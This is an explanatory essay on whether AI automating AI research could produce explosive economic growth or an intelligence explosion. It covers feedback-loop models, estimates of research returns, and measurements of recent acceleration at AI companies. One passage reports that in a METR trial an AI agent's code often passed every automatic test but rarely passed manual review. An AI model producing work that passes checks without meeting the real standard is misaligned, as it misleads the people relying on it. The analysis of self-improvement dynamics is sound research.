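Trammell and Korinek get a smaller effect than the doubling above when research is automated but production is not. With r at one third, long-run technology growth rises from one third to one half of the population growth rate. In their simplified version, output rises only in proportion to technology, which leaves out the extra capital that better technology brings.

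The temporary effect could be much larger. If AI software used computing as efficiently as the brain does, Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and at that rate would grow a thousandfold in a little over eight years. With r at 0.32, a thousandfold rise in research effort would eventually make technology about nine times as advanced. The new technology could include machines that do the remaining work in production. Automated research would then lead to explosive growth indirectly, even though its own loop was too weak to do so.

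The value of r could also differ once machines do the research. Human researchers have separate brains and can exchange ideas only slowly. A company that doubles its computing power could build one larger system instead of two separate ones, which might weaken the diminishing returns to adding research effort. Trammell and Korinek also cite work by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in which ideas get harder to find partly because people cannot consider large combinations of existing ideas at once. AI that could consider larger combinations would raise φ. But research may depend on information that only ordinary economic activity produces, such as how a new product performs in use. Millions of virtual researchers would then have to wait for production to generate more of it.

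Incentives could also limit the loop, because in models of creative destruction faster invention cuts short the profits that pay for research. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which growth falls. In their example, invention takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. Faster progress in that stage shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other stage, where firms then invest less.

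### How much of research money already buys

In the Cobb-Douglas form, capital's share of research costs equals f, just as its share of income equals α, so research spending can give an early sign of whether the loop is getting stronger. Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson found in their 2024 paper *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* that AI makes research more capital-intensive. Trammell and Korinek cite the paper as evidence that capital's share of AI research is growing substantially and at an accelerating rate.

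If other fields came to rely on AI in the same way, output could buy a larger part of their research too. With r at 0.32 and labour's share at 0.6, the gain would rise from 0.11 to 0.27 if capital's share of all research rose from 20 to 50 percent. Long-run growth would then be about a fifth faster, which is still far from explosive. Capital's rising share may also overstate how far machines can replace researchers, because a laboratory might buy more chips to run larger experiments that still need people to design and interpret them.

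Production shows no comparable shift. Trammell and Korinek report that in data up to 2025, any rise in capital's share of income was modest and easily explained by other causes.

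## AI that improves AI: the software and hardware loops

In the US economy as a whole, ideas have become so hard to find that automating every research task would give the feedback loop a gain of only 0.53. Research on AI differs because its results, better software and chips, directly increase the amount of research that AI systems can do. Both technologies also have a higher r than the economy as a whole.

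### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that machines able to improve on their own design would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

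Good's premises establish only that each machine can design a better successor, not how much better, so they don't guarantee the "intelligence explosion" that he concluded would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent more capable, the second adds 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on the one before, but none is more than about 21 percent more capable than the first.

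The idea production function shows what is missing. Let S be the quality of AI software, and suppose AI systems do all the research on software with a fixed number of chips. If software twice as good does twice as much research, research effort is proportional to S, so

change in S = constant × S^λ × S^φ = constant × S^(λ+φ)

Growth is explosive if the exponent λ + φ is above one, or equivalently if r is above one. If λ is one and r is only 0.5, the exponent is zero, so software improves by the same absolute amount every year. Its percentage growth then falls towards zero, even though machines do all the research. Good's conclusion therefore needs a fourth premise, that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

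Writers on AI now use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" in several senses. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any increase in staff or computing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. A feedback loop alone is not enough to meet any of these definitions. For example, engineers have long used computers to design better chips without setting off an explosion in chip progress.

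### A model with three technologies

The model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues places the self-improving machine inside an economy that also makes goods, buys chips and does other kinds of research. It has three technologies: software quality (S), chip quality (H) and general technology (A), which is TFP in the rest of the economy. The first two determine how much work AI can do with a given number of chips:

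AI labour = number of chips × H × S

Doubling any one of the three doubles AI labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

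In each part of the economy, AI does a share f of the tasks that people used to do:

labour input = (AI labour)^f × (people)^(1−f)

The share can differ between producing output, software research, hardware research and general research. Output depends on general technology, ordinary capital and the labour input in production:

Y = A × K^α × (labour input in production)^(1−α)

Each technology has its own idea production function. For software it is

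new software per year = constant × (labour input in software research)^λ × S^φ

The equations for chip quality and general technology have the same form, but each has its own λ and φ, and therefore its own r. The economy consumes part of its output and invests the rest in ordinary capital and more chips.

The model has two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, progress in one research field speeds up progress in others. For example, better software lets the same chips do more research on both software and chip design. In the economic loop, output pays for more research. More AI labour in production raises output, which buys more chips, and these do more research and production work.

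### How two weak loops make a strong one

An example with two technologies, software and chip quality, shows why these connections matter. It assumes that the number of chips is constant, AI does all the research on both technologies, and each has an r of 0.6 and a λ of one.

Neither field could sustain an explosion by itself. When software quality doubles, AI labour doubles too, but keeping software growing at the same percentage rate now takes 3.2 times as much research effort, so growth slows. The same is true of chip quality. But if both double together, AI labour quadruples, which is more than the 3.2 times required in each field, and both fields speed up by about a quarter. Ideas in each field still get harder to find just as quickly, but the combined increase in AI labour is enough to outweigh this.

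Tracing a 1 percent rise in AI labour around the loop gives the same result. The rise eventually makes software and chips each 0.6 percent better. AI labour is proportional to software quality times chip quality, so it rises by about 1.2 percent. The table shows how much each later round adds.

| Round | Rise in AI labour if only software improves | Rise if software and chips both improve |
|---|---|---|
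| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.36% | 1.44% |
| 3 | 0.22% | 1.73% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 6.2% |

The general version of the model also includes direct spillovers between research fields, which make each loop stronger than its own r would suggest.

### The condition for an explosion

In the full model, with a constant population, a 1 percent rise in AI labour has four effects:

1. Output rises by f percent, using the automated share of production, once ordinary capital has caught up. It then buys f percent more chips.
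2. Software quality rises by f × r percent, using the values for software research.
3. Chip quality rises by f × r percent, using the values for hardware research.
4. General technology rises by f × r percent. Output rises by that amount divided by labour's share of income, 1 − α, and buys that many more chips.

All four raise AI labour again, so their sum is the gain of the whole loop. Growth is explosive when

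f_output + f_software × r_software + f_hardware × r_hardware + f_general × r_general / (1 − α) > 1

Here, labour's share means its share before AI takes over any tasks. If AI does no research on software or chips, the condition becomes the whole-economy condition from the previous section, because automating production lowers the share of income left for labour.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues take r from the historical record, using 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general technology. With labour's share at 0.6, automating all of a sector's tasks adds 1 to the gain if the sector is production, 1 if it is software research, 5 if it is hardware research and 0.53 if it is general research. These sum to 7.53, so automating about 13 percent of the tasks in every sector is enough to bring the gain to 1. The table gives the thresholds when AI takes over only some kinds of work.

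| Where AI takes over tasks | Gain if it takes over all of them | Share needed to reach a gain of one |
|---|---|---|
| Every sector | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Production | 1 | 100% |
| General research | 0.53 | impossible |

Growth would be much faster even before the economy reached the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8 percent of all tasks would double the long-run growth rate of output. With the rounded values above and a growing population, automating about 7 percent doubles it. Automating 10 percent multiplies the growth rate by 3.6, and automating 12 percent multiplies it by 9. Each extra percentage point of automation adds more to growth than the last because it strengthens every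 later round of the loop.

The 13 percent threshold is low partly because the model sets θ to one, which means that the tasks people still do never become a bottleneck. The column describes this assumption as unrealistic. The threshold also covers production, not just research, so a company whose AI writes 13 percent of its code has not reached it. AI would also have to take over 13 percent of the work in factories, hospitals and building sites, or a correspondingly larger share of chip research.

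### Why hardware counts most

A 10 percent improvement in software and a 10 percent improvement in chips add equally to AI labour, but the chip improvement takes less research. Because r is 5 for chips and 1 for software, automating a hardware research task adds five times as much to the gain as automating a software research task.

The column says that a hardware research task counts about ten times as much as a task in the production of final goods, but the condition gives a ratio of five. The intended comparison may be with general research, for which the ratio is about nine.

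The value of 5 is probably too high for AI researchers alone, because it comes from the growth of all research spending, including equipment. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note from the organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that human thinking is 60 percent of the input to chip research, which lowers r from 5 to 3. They then double it to 6, because companies can use better chips both to run more AI systems and to train more capable ones. They reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are running out, and somewhat further because many experts think current chip technology is approaching physical limits. They still think r is probably above one.

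If r were 3, hardware would still matter more than anything else, but the thresholds would be higher. The threshold would rise from 13 to 18 percent for automating every sector equally, from 17 to 25 percent for automating software and hardware research together, and from 20 to 33 percent for automating hardware research alone.

But the condition leaves out delays. It describes long-run growth and assumes that a better chip design increases AI labour at once. A chip maker has to manufacture the new design first, sometimes in a factory that takes years to build, while a company that improves its software can run the new version almost immediately on chips it already owns. So although hardware research has the largest effect on whether growth explodes, software research can produce the first acceleration.

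The Forethought note treats chip production as a separate loop, in which robots build the factories that make more chips. In the model, this corresponds to spending output on chips. Once robots do all the work, this loop resembles the AK model, so r starts at about one, and any improvement in robot technology raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

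Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put rough odds on each loop being strong enough to keep accelerating after AI has fully automated the work in it:

| What AI improves | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% |
| Chip production | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

The odds for combined loops are higher because their values of r add up, as in the two-technology case. They rise less than they would if the loops were independent, because some problems would weaken all three at once, such as extra intelligence helping research very little. The odds are judgements about technology alone and leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow down. The most reliable loop is also the hardest to complete, since it needs robots that can do the physical work.

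### Infinity in six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated how soon an explosion might come if AI did all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. In their simulation, output becomes infinite in about six years. Automating software research alone brings the gain to exactly one in this case, and automating 5 percent of tasks elsewhere raises it to 1.33. Hardware research accounts for 0.25 of that increase.

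| Tasks that AI takes over | Gain | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |

The first economy explodes sooner than the second even though its gain is smaller. The gain determines whether growth explodes, but the date also depends on how fast each technology is improving initially, and the first economy has automated software, which improves fastest. The simulation assumes that research effort in software grows by 110 percent a year. With an r of one, software quality improves at the same rate. By comparison, transistor counts have grown by about 35 percent a year and general technology by about 1 percent.

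Halving the speed of everything in the simulation would double the time until each of these dates. The calibration uses the pace of AI research in recent years, when companies were hiring quickly and buying far more computing power every year. A slower starting pace would delay the explosion but wouldn't change the thresholds.

The simulation also assumes very high rates of investment, so extra output quickly becomes extra chips. Such high investment has some precedent. According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are investing more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But part of the growth in computing came from companies spending a rising share of income on chips, and no economy can raise that share forever. Once the share stops rising, the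 number of chips can grow only as fast as output and falling prices allow.

The third assumption is again that θ equals one. The working paper finds that growth can still explode with a lower θ, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The six-year figure therefore shows how fast the loops could run if nothing obstructed them, and is a poor forecast of when output would rise.

### The time each round takes

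The equations reach infinity because in them every improvement feeds back instantly and continuously. Real AI research proceeds in rounds, in which researchers design a system, train it and use it to work on the next one. Chan and colleagues report that training alone can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this delay changes the mathematics.

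If a system starts with a capability of 1 and adds the square of its current capability in each round, its capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes 3 million in the fifth round. It never becomes infinite, because each round adds a finite amount. If capability instead grew continuously, at a rate per round equal to its current square, it would become infinite by the end of the first round.

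A true singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI systems take over all the research behind this. After each doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long, and infinitely many fit into four years. If the second round instead took half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time would grow without limit and capability would stay finite at every date.

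How short a round can become depends partly on research. Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from AI research could overcome diminishing returns. In a summary of the report, they point out that better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI researchers could keep shortening them. Companies can also improve an existing model after its initial training instead of starting again. Ord replies that these savings must eventually reach a limit, because training a system always takes some time.

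A minimum time per round rules out explosive growth in the strict sense, but not growth that keeps speeding up. In the example above, five three-month rounds would still take capability from 1 to over 3 million in 15 months. Ord also gives a continuous equation in which each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Growth then eventually overtakes every exponential without reaching infinity at any date. Ord considered this a narrow special case before accounting for the length of the rounds. When rounds cannot become arbitrarily short, this kind of growth is the normal result of a strong loop.

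Every such process must also run into other limits. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below one eventually as software approaches what its hardware can physically do, though nobody knows how much software can improve before then. In practice, the size of that improvement matters more than whether an idealised equation reaches infinity.

### Software on its own

A software-only loop could start soonest, because it needs no new factories or additional chips. Its condition for explosive growth is also the hardest to judge. If AI does all the research and nothing else in the economy changes, growth explodes only if r is above one, and estimates of r range from below one to above it.

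Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for r after allowing for the limited computing available for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Both start from measured gains in efficiency. For training image-recognition systems, r is about 1.4. In other kinds of software, it ranges from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems, with linear programming at 1.1. Davidson and Houlden raise their estimate because software research also makes AI more capable, then lower it because AI researchers would have to share a fixed amount of computing for their experiments.

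Estimates for AI itself are no more precise. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but only one of the three 90 percent ranges lies entirely above one.

Small differences in r have large effects on speed. Chan and colleagues average the three central estimates to get an r of about 1.4. Software improvements alone currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that r, with full automation and no other obstacles, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today, or a year's worth of today's progress every five weeks. The equation gives infinite speed about two months later, which is a reason not to rely on it much beyond a tenfold speedup.

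The example also depends on an unusually high λ of 1.4. At that value, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their discoveries by 2.6, whereas growth models usually assume it at most doubles them. If λ were one and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. If software could improve only a thousandfold before its r fell below one, progress would peak at about 15 times today's speed with a λ of 1.4, or about 7 times with a λ of one.

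The historical r may be too high for a case in which the stock of chips is fixed. Software and computing power grew together in the years the data cover, and some software improvements worked well only because computers had become larger. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would have fewer opportunities for such improvements. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, and including them would raise r.

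Another difficulty is that existing estimates measure how efficiently companies can train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently they can run one. If a new method halves the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it, a company cannot use the method to run more researchers. It could train a more capable model for the same money, but nobody knows how many additional researchers that improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two are proportional, and call the assumption potentially questionable.

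### Cheaper researchers and better ones

The standard equations treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, so enough weak researchers can always replace one outstanding researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equations imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

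AI has to become both cheaper to run and able to do more research tasks. If it can do 90 percent of the tasks and only becomes cheaper, work on those tasks becomes abundant, but the remaining 10 percent limit how fast the whole project moves. If it learns to do the remaining tasks but becomes no cheaper, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow. Each kind of progress has its own r, and growth explodes only if both are above one.

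In some models, such as the one by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI improves only in efficiency. Ord regards these models as a lower limit on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That reasoning holds once AI can do every research task. Before then, Tadepalli's result means that an efficiency model with full automation can be too optimistic, because it assumes that AI already has the capabilities the loop requires.

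Tadepalli estimates an r of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate combines the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, with how research tasks vary in length. It depends on the assumption that AI will keep mastering longer tasks in the same pattern, so that each 1 percent improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of research tasks only people can do by a constant percentage.

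Tadepalli then repeated the calculation many times, each time drawing the value of every input at random from its plausible range. An explosion driven by software alone occurred in 49 percent of the draws, close to the even odds in the Forethought note. Efficiency had the lower r in 80 percent of the draws. The result depends most on how fast AI has recently become more efficient, because published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

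## How strong the AI research loop is now

The condition that r must exceed one for software to improve explosively assumes that AI does all of a company's research. In 2026 AI does a large part of that work at the leading companies but not all of it, so a test of the current loop has to allow for partial automation. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test of whether AI progress would keep speeding up if a company stopped adding staff and chips.

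### A test with three factors

Suppose a company finds a better training algorithm. The same chips can then train a more capable model, the more capable model gets more research done, and the additional research produces still better algorithms. Each of these steps has its own elasticity, and their product is the gain of the loop:

gain = response of capability to better algorithms × response of research effort to capability × r

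As before, the loop sustains itself if the gain is above one.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among past models, scores rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since it lets a company get twice as much out of the same training run. This gives a coefficient of about 6.5 on the natural log of efficiency, so a 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. They set r to 1.

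With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if doubling the efficiency of algorithms at least doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points to a model's score, so each point has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, compounded continuously. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research effort by that much.

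Nobody has measured that switch, but a longer comparison gives a rough figure. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic reported in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold rise is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent a point. The gain is then 6.5 × 0.087 × 1, or 0.56.

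Even a loop that weak would eventually make algorithms improve at least 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI's help, given the same growth in staff and chips (1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3).

### How much faster AI makes researchers

The fourfold figure comes from people's own estimates, which have been badly wrong before. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which software developers worked on real tasks with and without AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. METR also gave a few of the tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. The trial used tools from early 2025 that are now long outdated, so it is better evidence of how reliable self-reports are than of how useful AI is today.

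Later estimates are higher but vary widely. A follow-up study by METR found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that this is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Technical workers who answered a METR survey in 2026 estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

Even if Anthropic's staff judged their speed correctly, quadrupling each person's work wouldn't necessarily quadruple the amount of research. A team that writes code four times as fast may still wait as long for its experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If people's work had the same one-third weight in research effort, quadrupling it would raise research effort by only 59 percent (4^⅓ ≈ 1.59).

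The amount of code written is a check that doesn't depend on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that, under standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when AI can easily produce long programs. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

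The fourfold figure probably overstates the total, but spreading it evenly over 16 points probably understates the effect of the latest points. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's own records, reported by Chan and colleagues, show how recent the change is. AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

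The table shows how these corrections change the gain. The first row is the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, and the other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Research effort added per point | r | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold rise over 16 points | 9% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Twofold rise over 16 points | 4% | 1 | 0.28 |
| Fourfold rise in people's work only, with a weight of one third | 3% | 1 | 0.19 |
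| Fourfold rise, all of it in the last 8 points | 17% | 1 | 1.13 |
| Fourfold rise over 16 points, with algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 2.1 | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. The last row shows that their conclusion depends as much on r as on how much AI helps researchers.

One experiment suggests that running more AI researchers would not help much. METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1 percent of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements for less, but progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham compares them to apple pickers who quickly strip the lower branches. The agents' results come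 from a single run, and a more capable model might find harder improvements.

### Whether progress has already sped up

Researchers can also measure the pace of progress directly, without estimating the separate factors behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

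The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

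METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

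Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI plausibly explains the difference. In a filing for investors, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that review.

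If progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone made it about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive the same figure from METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's revised forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 percent. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. One of their methods extrapolates how much research effort each index point adds, which Cunningham and colleagues could not measure. If that amount keeps rising in a straight line, such AI arrives between July and December 2027. Their other simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. However,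 all of these methods extend trends that are at most a few years old, and METR's report influenced the forecast more than any other source.

For better algorithms alone to make total progress 1.7 times as fast, their efficiency would have to rise about 19-fold a year. In the past, it roughly tripled each year while training computing grew about 4.5-fold, so algorithms supplied a little over 40 percent of the progress. Part of the acceleration may therefore have come from better training data or a faster rise in computing, unless AI has made algorithmic research far more productive than the surveys suggest.

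The figure also doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. A constant gain of 0.41 would eventually make progress 1.7 times as fast, but no faster. A loop with a gain above one would keep speeding up progress even if Anthropic stopped hiring and buying chips, but the company is still doing both.

Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

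Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks when Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build its successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this loop runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

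AI could be a major factor in every new model without making progress any faster, because steady progress requires more research effort each year and AI could be supplying most of the increase. Frequent releases are weak evidence of acceleration, because a company can divide the same improvement among more models.

Better measurements may be slow to arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

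### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If ideas multiply while the number of chips stays the same, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, θ, between researchers' work and computing. Careful design might let a team learn as much from ten experiments as a careless team does from a hundred, or there might be no substitute for running all hundred.

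Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each possibility means for a company with a fixed stock of chips whose AI can do all of a researcher's work:

- If θ is above one, thinking can replace experiments, and software improves explosively when r is above one.
- If θ is exactly one, r times the weight of researchers' work in research must exceed one. With a weight of one half, r would have to be above 2.
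- If θ is below one, the chips put a ceiling on research effort, and growth is explosive only if φ is above one. A constant team of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated θ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy much more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will not. In the data, each 1 percent rise in the relative wage went with 2.58 percent more computing per employee, so their estimate of θ is 2.58, well above one.

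Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, this time counting how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run, because experiments may have to grow with those models to be informative. They estimated θ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

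The two results differ because computing got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. For example, if wages stay the same, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and the leading models come to use 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If computing is the right unit, its price was falling as that share grew, which suggests that it can replace people. But the price was rising if the right unit is an experiment, and the growing share then suggests that companies could not manage without experiments.

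The table shows how the estimates change with the data and the method.

| Data or method | θ, counting computing | θ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The case for easy substitution is weaker than it would appear from the figure of 2.58, because the other estimate falls just below one when Whitfill and Wu calculate prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but that is true only of the last column.

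The estimate based on large experiments has a more serious problem. Companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. As a result, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A different ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

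AI researchers might also weaken the limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, although other small tests may be poor predictors of what works in the largest models.

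The stock of chips has been doubling about every seven months. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which gives each company a small economic loop of its own, although investors still provide most of the money. A shortage of experiments would slow the software loop to the pace at which companies can add chips, which is currently fast.

### Better algorithms need larger training runs

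Computing may also matter because some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only in large training runs. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform equally well.

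Most of the changes tested in the study made training less than twice as efficient. All of them together made it 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times. Including published estimates for improvements the study could not test, the total gain was still less than 100 times.

Larger runs explain much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes with the transformer and with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with model size, and they extrapolated that it reached 352-fold at 2023 computing budgets. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed 3.7-fold, and all other changes contributed 2.6-fold, which multiplies to a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better balance, which both help more in larger runs, account for 88 percent of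 that gain on a logarithmic scale.

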